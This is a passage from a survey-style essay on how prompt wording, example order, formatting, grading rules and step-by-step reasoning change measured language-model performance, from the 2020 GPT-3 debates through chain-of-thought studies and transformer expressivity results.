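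2. If it gives correct answers that are too good to be luck, and the prompt did not supply them, then the model must have the knowledge.
3. If it gives wrong answers, it may lack the knowledge, or the prompt or settings may have been bad.
4. No tester can try every prompt and every setting.
5. So a success can show that the knowledge is there, but no set of failures can show that it isn't.

For Gwern, then, "The question is not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works."

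Gwern supports this with a comparison to IQ tests, where it is hard to get a top score by accident but very easy to get a low one on purpose. A psychologist who tests a child therefore has to find out whether the child is frightened, bored or unused to the language. Reporting the score of a child who dislikes the tester would be malpractice. The comparison explains well why successes count for more than failures. But a psychologist usually has other evidence that the child can think, if only from talking to the child, whereas people were still arguing about whether GPT-3 could think.

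The other comparison is with surveys, in which about 4% of respondents will agree that lizard people rule the earth and some report having had a fatal heart attack. They may be joking, bored or careless, and nobody concludes from such answers that humans are mindless text generators. This is a good argument against dismissing GPT-3 because of a handful of silly replies, but a weaker one if it fails often, since a survey in which half of the answers were absurd would worry anybody.

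According to Gwern, four things usually explain a bad answer from GPT-3:

- The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the task needs more.
- The prompt is badly written or has too few examples.
- The division of text into tokens hides something the model needs, such as the individual digits of a number.
- Random sampling picks a poor continuation when the model rated a better one more highly.

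Gwern thought critics should rule these out before considering that language models can't do the task. Critics should therefore try several prompts and settings and look at where the answers go wrong, instead of publishing the first bad one. Marcus and Davis had mostly tried one wording per problem, at two settings, so by this standard they had shown very little.

Sabeti agreed with Gwern, writing in July 2020 that if GPT-3 fails at a task, "that only proves that your prompt didn't work". Sabeti had it write openings for a story with a made-up title and author, changing only the line above them. The prose was noticeably better when that line described the story as award-winning than when it described it as coming from a fan-fiction site, and the fan-fiction version had more spelling mistakes. Sabeti was the only judge and knew which prompt had produced each opening, but it is plausible that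 GPT-3 was imitating the kind of writer the prompt implied, in which case the worse prose doesn't show how well it could write.

The argument is convenient for anyone who believes in a model because it can excuse any failure. Whether it is sound is harder to judge than the slogan suggests.

### A right answer you can't rely on

Marcus and Davis anticipated this objection and reported in their article that GPT-3 could solve the grape juice problem with a different prompt. The new prompt stated that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, repeated the story, and gave two options. GPT-3 chose "This is a safe mixture."

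Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis were unimpressed, because "you have no way of knowing in advance which formulations will or won't" work. Somebody who already knows that grape juice is harmless can keep rewording the question until GPT-3 gives the right answer, but somebody who needs to find out can't tell which answer is right, because the wrong ones are equally fluent. Summers-Stay compared GPT-3 to an improvising actor who never breaks character and fakes whatever he doesn't know. You wouldn't take medical advice from such an actor playing a doctor, even if he had read some medicine.

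The successful prompt is also weaker evidence than it looks. It offered two options, so a random guess would be right half the time, and the article doesn't report asking the same question about bleach.

Marcus and Davis went further and claimed that GPT-3 learns correlations between words "and nothing more", and has no sense of how words relate to the world. They thought it wrote "You are now dead" only because phrases like that often follow phrases like "So you drink it". They may have been right about that example. But a few dozen stories that often come out wrong can't establish such a general claim, particularly when half of them come out right under one of the settings. The failures were reason enough not to trust GPT-3, but to show that it understood nothing, Marcus and Davis also had to explain its successes, and "cutting and pasting" is a weak explanation.

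So the two sides could look at the same transcript and both feel vindicated, because they applied different standards. GPT-3 often met Gwern's, which required only one prompt that worked, but failed Marcus and Davis's, which required prompts to work in general, including the ones ordinary users happen to write.

### Trying the same prompts again in 2022

Two years later, in *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) tried the six prompts that GPT-3 had failed in the magazine article on a newer version of the model. He marked four answers as right and gave half a point for the one about the lawyer in the bathing suit. In the new answer about grape juice, the only risk was to the taste of the drink. Alexander expected such mistakes to keep disappearing as models grew larger.

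He also thought that some of the original questions had been unfair. Marcus had once asked an earlier model to continue a story in which somebody leaves their keys in a pub and goes home. The story ended with "My keys are now", and GPT-3, given the same text, put the keys in a purse. Alexander pointed out that "now" suggests the keys have moved. When he asked GPT-3 directly where they were, it answered that they were on the table in the bar.

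In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus conceded that several examples no longer failed, that any one example might not hold up, and that about 150 tests run through other people's accounts could support only "a pretty good hunch". But he held that the general problems with physical, social and psychological reasoning remained and mattered more than particular strings of text. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* (2022), Alexander declined the bet because he agreed that they would. Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), objecting to Alexander's suggestion that Marcus thought the failures "prove" anything about statistical AI.

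Davis and Marcus (2022) point out in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that Alexander retried only failures, so his test could find improvement but never deterioration. Two of his four clear successes, the table and the cigarette, were prompts that the 2020 model had already handled at its other setting, so they are weak evidence that the model had improved.

Davis and Marcus reran 80 prompts, including ones GPT-3 had answered correctly in 2020, on the newer version at temperature 0.7. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The newer version failed some prompts that had succeeded before. In 2020, for example, GPT-3 had correctly answered that a log with six frogs has seven after two leave and three join, but the newer version answered five. The overall success rate rose from 45% in 2020 to 50%, which Davis and Marcus called a slight improvement.

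But the 45% combines two very different settings. The newer model's 50% is a large improvement on the 31% from 2020 at the same temperature, but a decline from the 59% at temperature 0. Neither comparison isolates the difference between the models, because other settings also differed and the newer model often wrote much longer continuations, with more room for mistakes. The juice stories are more informative than the totals. The newer model had the drinker spit out the bleach but said that the grape juice would probably be fine. It had not mastered the subject, though, since it also said that suntan lotion would have no effect.

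None of this shows whether the 2020 tests underestimated the 2020 model, because Alexander, like Davis and Marcus, mostly reran the same prompts on a later version that OpenAI had trained further. The published examples may even have been in its training data, as Marcus noted, though Alexander tried similar problems of his own and saw no sign of this.

Testers can also miss changes to the model. In January 2022 the economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with your eyes closed, and got four contradictory answers, including a question about whether he had a TV. In March he got the same sensible "no" twice. He then saw some answers change overnight. When he asked whether a teacher should assign grades with random numbers, the answer was evasive on 18 March and a firm "no" on 19 March. Smith suspected that OpenAI was paying people to correct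 the answers by hand. OpenAI denied it, and he withdrew the claim.

Smith had probably switched models without realising it. OpenAI offered two versions, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, and somebody who put Smith's questions to both found that the first matched his answers from 18 March and the second matched those from the 19th. If Smith had also reworded his questions that night, he could easily have credited the new wording with the improvement, and his results would have wrongly seemed to support Gwern's argument. To show that a better prompt brings out something an earlier test missed, a tester has to run both prompts on the same version of the model.

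## How much do wording, format and example order change a score?

In 2021 several research groups began to run this kind of comparison systematically, changing one thing about the prompt at a time. Some changes as small as swapping two examples or deleting a colon moved scores by tens of percentage points.

### The same examples in a different order

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, had GPT-3 label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, mostly using a version with 2.7 billion weights. They put four solved examples in the prompt and tried all 24 possible orders. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, barely better than chance, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. Order also mattered with only two examples, where the model got 88.5% right when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the same two reviews were swapped.

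Zhao and colleagues traced much of this to three biases in GPT-3. The first, majority label bias, is a tendency to repeat answers that are frequent in the prompt. When GPT-3 filled in missing facts after four solved examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated one from the examples, although only 24.7% of the correct answers did. The second, recency bias, is a tendency to repeat answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, GPT-3 called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. The third, common token bias, is a preference for words that were common in the training data. On a test with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

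A model with these biases may still be good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave most reviews a probability of more than 50% of being positive, so it labelled far too many of them positive. With a cut-off of 68%, it would have got 94% right, so the low score came from using 50% as the cut-off.

To correct for this, Zhao and colleagues estimate the bias by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", after the solved examples. An unbiased model would rate "N/A" as 50% positive, but with one prompt GPT-3 rated it 61.8% positive. They then divide the model's probability for each label by the probability it gave that label for the empty input:

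q_i = (p_i / c_i) / Σ_j (p_j / c_j)

Here p_i is the probability of label i for the real input, c_i is its probability for the content-free input, and q_i is the corrected probability. Suppose a model gives labels A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for the content-free input, and 0.6 and 0.4 for a real review. Then 0.6 / 0.7 is about 0.86 and 0.4 / 0.3 is about 1.33. Dividing each by their sum gives about 0.39 for A and 0.61 for B, so the correction changes the answer from A to B. The review lowered the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.6, so it must have counted in favour of B.

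This is called contextual calibration. With four examples in the prompt, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 61.0% to 85.9%. It also cut the standard deviation across sets of examples from 10.9 points to 1.3. The smaller model's accuracy on film reviews rose from 59.1% to 79.9%, but the largest model already scored 93.6% on the reviews and gained less than a point. The correction uses no extra solved examples, so the gains must come from information already in GPT-3's probabilities.

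The correction also depends on an arbitrary choice of content-free input. In one test, accuracy was 66.5% without the correction, 69.1% with "the" as the input, and 79.4% with "the man". For their main results, Zhao and colleagues averaged over three such inputs. They say the correction reduces the need to look for a good prompt but doesn't remove it.

An example order that works well on one model can work badly on another, so testers can't rely on one good order for every model. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, compared orders on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. An order that got 88.7% on one GPT-2 model got 51.6% on the next size down. The rankings of the orders on the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. Calibration raised the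 scores of a GPT-2 model but left its best and worst orders far apart.

Larger models' scores varied less on some tasks. On film reviews, the standard deviation was 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter model and 0.6 for the largest. But the largest model still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points when classifying sentences as subjective or objective. Because of the cost, Lu and colleagues tested the largest model on fewer orders and sets of examples than the others.

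They also noticed that bad orders usually made a model give nearly the same answer to everything. So they had the model write its own test inputs, without correct answers, and picked the orders that spread its predictions most evenly across the possible answers. For one GPT-2 model, this raised accuracy on film reviews from 74.5% to 84.8%, while choosing the orders with an answer key would have given 88.9%. This partly answers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who had complained that nobody can know in advance which formulations will work. But the method relies on the correct answers also being fairly evenly spread, and many real questions aren't like that. *Order Matters* (2025) still reports that orders that work well in general are hard to identify.

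### Answers that aren't on the list

The way testers grade multiple-choice questions can also make scores too low. Testers often compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options instead of letting it write an answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but isn't listed. That leaves little for the unusual phrase "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can get the highest probability of the four options.

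"Surface Form Competition" proposes dividing the probability of each option after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:". Contextual calibration uses nearly the same step. An option then scores well if the question makes it much more likely, even if it is a rare phrase. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, this raised the largest GPT-3 model's score from 33.2% to 58.0%. The usual method, which adjusts for the length of each option, gave 43.8%.

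The new rule gave that model its best score, or tied for it, on 10 of 16 test sets, but did much worse on some of the others. On HellaSwag, where the model has to choose a sensible continuation of a passage, it scored 53.5% with the new rule and 77.2% with the length adjustment. So no neutral scoring rule would have shown what GPT-3 could do on every test.

The evidence that competition from unlisted answers explains the gains is also weaker than Holtzman and colleagues suggest. To remove the competition, they reversed questions about cause and effect. Instead of comparing "it was crowded" and "it was 3 a.m." as endings to "The bar closed because", they put each option first and compared the probability of the same ending, "the bar closed". If competition had been lowering the scores based on raw probability, the reversal should have raised them. The scores rose for four of the eight models,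 fell for three and stayed the same for one. The largest model's score fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. Perhaps the reversed sentences were less natural, which would hide a real improvement, but these results only weakly support the explanation.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows when probability lost to rewordings of the listed answers can't change which one a model picks. Suppose the two leading options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30, and all unlisted strings together have 0.15. Even if all of the 0.15 belonged to rewordings of the second option, its total would be only 0.45, which is still below 0.55. The paper also finds that prompts raising the total probability a model gives the listed answers don't always make it more accurate.

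### Misleading instructions that work

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, found that changes that should matter a lot sometimes don't, which is the opposite of the problem described so far. They wrote more than 30 templates for a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Some templates described the task correctly, some described a different task, and some contained irrelevant remarks.

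T0++, a model trained on many tasks written as instructions, got 78% right without examples when the template's question was whether we are "justified in saying" the second sentence. Its accuracy was the same when the question was "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model actually answering that question would have scored 52.7%. T0++ still scored 72% when the template included a remark about how annoying inflections are and how lucky we are that Middle English lost most of them.

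The answer words often mattered more than the instruction. A small model called ALBERT, fine-tuned on 32 examples, scored 22.2 points lower when "no" meant that the second sentence followed from the first and "yes" meant that it didn't.

Webson and Pavlick fine-tuned most of their models on between 4 and 256 examples, which could teach the task regardless of the template. They didn't fine-tune GPT-3 but gave it 16 solved examples, and it did about as well with misleading or irrelevant templates as with proper ones. Those examples may have been enough to identify the task, which would fit Min and colleagues' finding that random labels did little harm. T0++ had no examples, and on average it did better with proper instructions. Still, its 78% on the grammar question shows that a high score isn't good evidence that a model followed its instructions. T0++ may have recognised a familiar pair of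 sentences and guessed what people usually want to know about them.

### Colons, capitals and spaces

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the formatting of prompts, such as the separator after "Passage", the use of capitals, and whether options had letters or Roman numerals. They kept the instructions, the examples and their order fixed. They tried ten formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and recorded the spread, the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy for each task. The median spread was 7.5 points across several open models.

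When a LLaMA-2 model sorted passages into four types of stereotype, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" in the prompt raised its accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would get about 25%, so at 4.3% the model must have been repeating the same kind of mistake. This looks more like a bias towards one label than an inability to tell the types apart.

Formats are also hard to improve step by step. Sclar and colleagues tested series of three formats, each one small change away from the last. Accuracy moved steadily in one direction in about a third of the series, as you would expect if the three scores were in random order. If removing a colon helps, a tester therefore has little reason to expect another such change to help further.

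This sensitivity to format makes comparisons between models less reliable. When one of two LLaMA-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion weights, led by at least 2 points under one format, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least 2 points under another. GPT-3.5, a commercial model, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, though over 320 formats rather than ten. Adding formats can widen the spread but cannot narrow it, because each new one may be the best or worst so far.

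### Is the grader to blame?

Developers now train models to handle questions phrased in many ways, so a paraphrase seems unlikely to confuse them badly. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected that rigid grading caused much of the apparent sensitivity. They tested four open and three commercial models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each.

Their most striking result concerns Gemma-2, an open Google model with 9 billion weights, on a set of school science questions called ARC-Challenge. When they graded it by comparing the probabilities of the listed options, its accuracy ran from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Then they let it write its answers and had another language model judge whether each one matched the correct answer. The standard deviation fell to 0.005, and the average accuracy was about 0.90. (Hua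 and colleagues also give a range of 0.17 under the second method. Twelve scores with that range can't have a standard deviation of 0.005, so they probably meant 0.017.)

Random guessing would get an accuracy of 0.25 on questions with four options. Some templates probably led Gemma-2 to begin its answer in a form the grader didn't check for, so the probabilities of the listed options were a poor guide to which answer it would have given. This is more plausible than a paraphrase removing the model's knowledge of school science.

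The new grader also made comparisons between models more stable. The average correlation between different templates' rankings of the four open models rose from 0.30 under the old method to 0.92. The grader doesn't have to be a language model. For a set of maths problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and the results were about as stable as with the model judge.

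Grading explains only part of the score changes in the older studies. Sclar and colleagues found that 24% of single formatting changes shifted accuracy by at least 5 points when they required an exact match, but 11% did when they compared probabilities, so changing the grading method removed about half of these large shifts. Some example orders also make GPT-3 call almost every film review negative, and many of those answers are wrong however leniently they are graded.

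*Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) found score differences of up to 15% in newer models that take both images and text, including GPT-4o. In a manual check on two models, the software that read the answers agreed with a human reader more than 99% of the time. But some of the 61 prompts changed much more than the wording. One told the model to act as a careless student who often makes mistakes, and another said there was a 25% chance that the answer was A. A lower score with the careless-student prompt may only show that the model followed the instruction.

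### Typos in front of newer models

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, along with several open ones. They made four kinds of change to the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks. Word-level changes included typos, missing small words and badly placed spaces. Padding put extra characters, such as quotation marks or blank lines, around the prompt. Added context included things like a persona or an emotional phrase. The paraphrases came from GPT-4o. This is how many percentage points some of the models lost under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks:

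| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 (32 billion weights) | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing the questions made almost no difference for most of these models, which is consistent with Hua and colleagues' findings. This may be partly because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have clarified unclear questions. GPT-5 is the exception, but Romanou and colleagues ran it at its minimum reasoning setting, so its figures may not reflect its normal performance.

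The losses from word-level changes are harder to dismiss, and the two commercial models were no more robust to these changes than the open ones. But the losses may not count as prompt sensitivity in the usual sense. People and a language model checked altered questions and judged that 99.8% still contained all the crucial information. Even so, questions with missing words and broken spacing take some skill to read, and many people would make more mistakes on them too. That would make the altered test slightly harder, so we should expect lower scores.

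Claude Opus 4.5 was more accurate overall when it could write out its reasoning, but three of the word-level changes still lowered its score by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 points without written reasoning.

### A gap of 74.7 points

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent figure, an average gap of 74.7 points between best-case and worst-case accuracy. It tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion weights on school maths, harder maths and general knowledge. A language model reworded each problem about 20 times, a second checked that the answer was still the same, and a third graded the results. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, scored 93.4% on the original school maths problems, 99.2% in the best case and 38.2% in the worst.

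The worst case counts a problem as correct only if the model gets every version right, and the best case counts it if the model gets any version right, which also rewards lucky guesses. Phi-4's worst-case score of 38.2% therefore doesn't mean that any single phrasing lowers its accuracy that far. If a model got 95% of problems right under every wording but missed a random set of problems each time, then with 21 versions of each problem its worst-case score would be 0.95^21, or about 34%, and its best-case score would be practically 100%.

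Real mistakes aren't spread out so randomly, and some rewordings did more harm than others. Adding whitespace turned 11.7% of correct answers wrong, while breaking a problem into a series of questions turned 48.9% wrong. But no human checked that the reworded problems could still be solved. In the study's example of a problem broken into questions, Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information. The problem was about the total thickness of four books. Thakur and colleagues print only part of the reworded version, and that part contains none of the measurements, so Phi-4 was right if the rest left them out too.

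The choice of grader also matters here. Thakur and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models writing, checking and grading the problems. The gains and losses they report add up to a gap of about 60 points in the lowest case, rather than 74.7. The ranking of models by fragility was almost the same, but that agreement can't rule out a mistake that all the graders share.

They also conclude that the best models depend most on how a prompt is worded, because those models lose far more from rewording than they gain. This is at least partly a result of how they count, since a model that starts at 93% can gain at most 7 points but can lose 93. Judged by worst-case scores, the stronger model is much less fragile. Phi-4 still solved 38.2% of the school maths problems in the worst case, while Mistral-7B, which started at 48.4%, solved only 2.8%.

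The results from Hua and colleagues and from Thakur and colleagues are compatible. Hua and colleagues mainly report how much a model's overall score changes, and that score can stay the same while individual answers change. Their human graders checked answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, and 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. On the other 27%, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. Thakur and colleagues' way of counting would make that a 27-point gap between the best and worst case, and a 48-point gap on a set of very hard science questions.

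The rest of the difference probably comes from the kinds of rewording, the number of versions and the models. But even a stable average can hide changes on individual questions. In the best example of a stable score, Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, accuracy was about 90% with each of the 12 templates. Yet on 14% of the questions that people checked, whether Gemma-2 answered correctly depended on the template.

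## Why do models solve problems in steps that they fail in one?

Deleting a colon or swapping two examples still leaves the model going straight from the question to the answer. Letting the model write something before answering led to much larger gains. The 2020 retest of Word in Context did this on a small scale by having GPT-3 explain the word in each sentence before comparing the two meanings. The effect was bigger on arithmetic and other problems that take several steps.

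### Sums in AI Dungeon

When users asked GPT-3 only for the answer to a multiplication problem, it usually got it wrong. Players of AI Dungeon and other early users found that they could get the right answer by setting up a dialogue with a fictional character who worked through the problem step by step. In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern dates this discovery to July 2020, only weeks after OpenAI began letting outsiders use GPT-3.

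Another user, also working through AI Dungeon, got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by recursion, which means adding the first number to the sum of the rest. The user mentioned in the opening question that the answer had two steps. GPT-3 explained the first step badly, then recovered after another prompt. The user then ran two sessions, one to pick out the first number in the list and one to keep a running total. GPT-3 managed small additions but struggled with large ones, and a full run needed two retries.

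Someone else pasted in the same opening question and got a muddled reply. Another reader warned that the most widely shared demonstrations will tend to hide how much work the human is doing. Here, the human split up the problem and carried results between the sessions. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that GPT-3 could do most of the steps, but weak evidence that it could have organised them by itself.

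### Scratchpads

Academic researchers rediscovered the trick more than once. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, a model first wrote that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and finally the answer, 86. The researchers put spaces between the digits so that each became its own token, which avoided the uneven splitting that made arithmetic harder for GPT-3.

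"Show Your Work" (Nye et al., 2021) fine-tuned models with up to 1 billion weights on 100,000 addition problems with numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models solved these problems if they had a scratchpad, where they wrote out the intermediate steps. Models without one failed at every size. On longer numbers, of nine or ten digits, models with a scratchpad improved steadily as they got larger, while those without one failed completely.

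When models add numbers, the benefit of a scratchpad evidently depends on writing the steps at the time of answering. Training on scratchpads also shows a model every carry, which might simply teach it addition better. To check, Nye and colleagues took models trained with a scratchpad and trained them further to give the answer directly. These models did no better than models that had never used one.

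The scratchpad also helped without any fine-tuning. With four solved examples in the prompt, a model with 137 billion weights evaluated 8.8% of polynomials correctly when it answered directly and 20.1% when it wrote out each term. When it predicted the output of short artificial Python programs, its score rose from 11% to 26.5%. But the scratchpad score would have been roughly zero under the original grading rule, which required a final variable named "output", because the model kept using the name from inside the function. Nye and colleagues noticed this and changed the rule, which seems reasonable, but a less careful tester might have concluded that scratchpads made the model worse.

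Working in steps helped one model only after a lot of practice. After fine-tuning on 374 problems, the model solved 10.3% of test tasks on human-written programs directly, but only 5.1% with a scratchpad, an unusual format in which it wrote out the program's state line by line. Adding about 17,000 programs that the model itself had generated raised the scratchpad score to 17.3%, while the direct score fell to 5.1%. With further training data, the scratchpad score reached 26.6%.

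### Eight worked examples

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got large gains from prompting alone. They wrote a prompt containing eight maths problems, each with a few sentences of working before the answer. The model then tended to write similar working for the new problem, which they called a chain of thought.

One test question concerned a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the solved examples in its prompt gave only the answers. When the examples also showed the working, it wrote that 23 - 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

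The main benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that take several steps. LaMDA and PaLM are Google models. The GPT-3 models here are later versions that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and their sizes are Wei and colleagues' best guess. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Weights | Answer only | With working |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 series | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 |
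| GPT-3 series | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 series | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex | not given | 19.7 | 63.1 |

The previous best score was 55%, from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on such problems and paired with a second model that checked its answers. PaLM beat that with eight examples and no fine-tuning. A tester who used only the ordinary prompt would have concluded that PaLM failed more than 80% of these problems.

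The gains were concentrated on problems with several steps. On MultiArith, a set of these problems, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 33.8% to 91.7%. Its accuracy fell slightly on problems that took a single operation, from 90.9% to 88.8%, and fell from 79.5% to 73.5% on a set of common-sense questions. Asking a model to show its working doesn't always improve its score, so a tester who wants the best score has to try prompts with and without that request.

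Wei and colleagues tested several explanations on LaMDA's largest version. To test whether the model just needed more tokens to compute with, they had it write a row of dots before the answer. It scored 6.4% on GSM8K, about the same as with no working. To test whether the equation was the useful part, they had it write only an equation. It scored 5.4%, although on easier problems the equation brought most of the benefit. They also put the working after the answer in the examples, and the model scored 6.1%. They took this to show that the working does more than remind the model of relevant knowledge. The result does show that seeing worked solutions in the prompt isn't enough. But a model that answers first can't use its own working to remind itself of anything, so the working might still help only as a reminder.

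They also read the working behind 50 of LaMDA's correct answers and found it sound in all but one or two. Of 50 wrong answers, 46% had working that was nearly right, with a flaw such as a calculation error or a missing step. The rest had serious errors in understanding or coherence.

The working still had to suit the task. When Wei and colleagues asked LaMDA whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or hadn't flipped it, the model scored 99.6% with worked examples written by one person and 71.4% with those written by another. Without working, it scored about 50%, which is chance. In a preliminary experiment on reversing a list of five items, two of the researchers tried their best and couldn't write working that helped, but a third wrote working that let the model solve the task perfectly. Without the third researcher's attempt, the other two could reasonably have reported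 that the model couldn't reverse a list.

Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting "only provides a lower bound" on what a language model can do.

### "Let's think step by step"

Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the worked examples weren't necessary. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write. Then they gave the model its own text back, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the number that came next.

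With text-davinci-002, the largest of the GPT-3 models in the table above, this raised the score on MultiArith from 17.7% to 78.7% and on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. PaLM improved by similar amounts. Eight solved examples without working brought text-davinci-002 only to 33.8% and 15.6%, a much smaller gain than the five words gave. Eight examples with working did better than either, at 93.0% and 48.7%.

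Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 phrases on MultiArith. Here are some of them:

| Text added after the question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1 |

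In 2021, Reynolds and McDonell suggested the phrase about splitting the problem into steps, but they didn't measure its effect. The word "First," did almost as well as the best phrase. It isn't an instruction, but it makes a list of steps the likely continuation of the text. Extra text alone didn't help, since the remarks about magic and the weather slightly lowered the score.

Some of the other gains are smaller than they look. Kojima and colleagues report that the phrase raised accuracy on coin flips from 12.8% to 91.4%. But the question has two possible answers, so a score of 12.8% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. With the plainer ending "The answer is", the model scored 53.8% without reasoning and 87.8% with it. That gain is still large, but less than half the size of the first. On GSM8K, the choice of ending made little difference.

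The phrase didn't raise accuracy on common-sense questions. In one example, the model reasoned that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, so it answered "house". The expected answer was "child's room", which the model had chosen when it answered without reasoning. On the maths problems, the model sometimes reached the right answer, kept writing, and changed it to a wrong one.

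### BIG-Bench Hard

These results made older comparisons between models and people look doubtful. BIG-Bench contains more than 200 tasks, on subjects from linguistics to biology, and human raters have also attempted many of them. According to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023), the best models had already beaten the average rater on 65% of the tasks.

In 2022, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues assembled BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which no reported model had beaten the average human rater. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports that they left out tasks that had too few examples, no human scores, or answers that were hard to grade. When they retested the models with written reasoning added to the examples in the prompt, Codex beat the average rater on 17 of the 23 tasks and PaLM on 10.

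For those tasks, the earlier failure had depended on asking for the answer directly. But beating the average rater on them is easier than it sounds. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduces a harder replacement, points out that most of the tasks need only a few steps of reasoning and that some have shortcuts. In a task about naming shapes from drawing commands, the answer was "triangle" whenever three of the commands drew a line. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* also found that examples with illogical reasoning raised scores on BIG-Bench Hard about as much as examples with sound reasoning. Min and colleagues had found a similar result for few-shot examples with wrong answers. The examples of reasoning seem to have worked mainly by getting the model to write its own.

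### What the written steps add

A transformer, the type of network behind all these models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, however hard the question is. GPT-3 has 96 layers. A calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass.

The limit remains even though later tokens can draw on the calculations made for earlier ones, because a result that first appears in layer 60 is available only to the layers above it. If the model writes the result down as a token, that token enters at the first layer, and the next pass can use all 96 layers to build on it. This would explain why LaMDA gained nothing from dots, which gave it more passes but didn't feed any intermediate results back in.

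Nye and colleagues gave roughly this explanation in 2021, and theorists have since made part of it precise. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in almost all known results, transformers that don't write out steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of any length, as long as the number of gates doesn't grow too fast with the length. Computer scientists believe that many problems with an easy step-by-step solution lie outside this class, such as keeping track of five objects through a long series of shuffles.

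Two theorems describe what writing adds:

- Merrill and Sabharwal prove, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), that the gain depends on how fast the number of written steps grows with the length of the input. Logarithmic growth adds little and linear growth adds more. With polynomial growth, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.
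- Li and colleagues prove, in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can use T written steps to solve any problem that a circuit with T logic gates can solve. It can do so by writing down the output of one gate at a time and looking up earlier outputs when it needs them.

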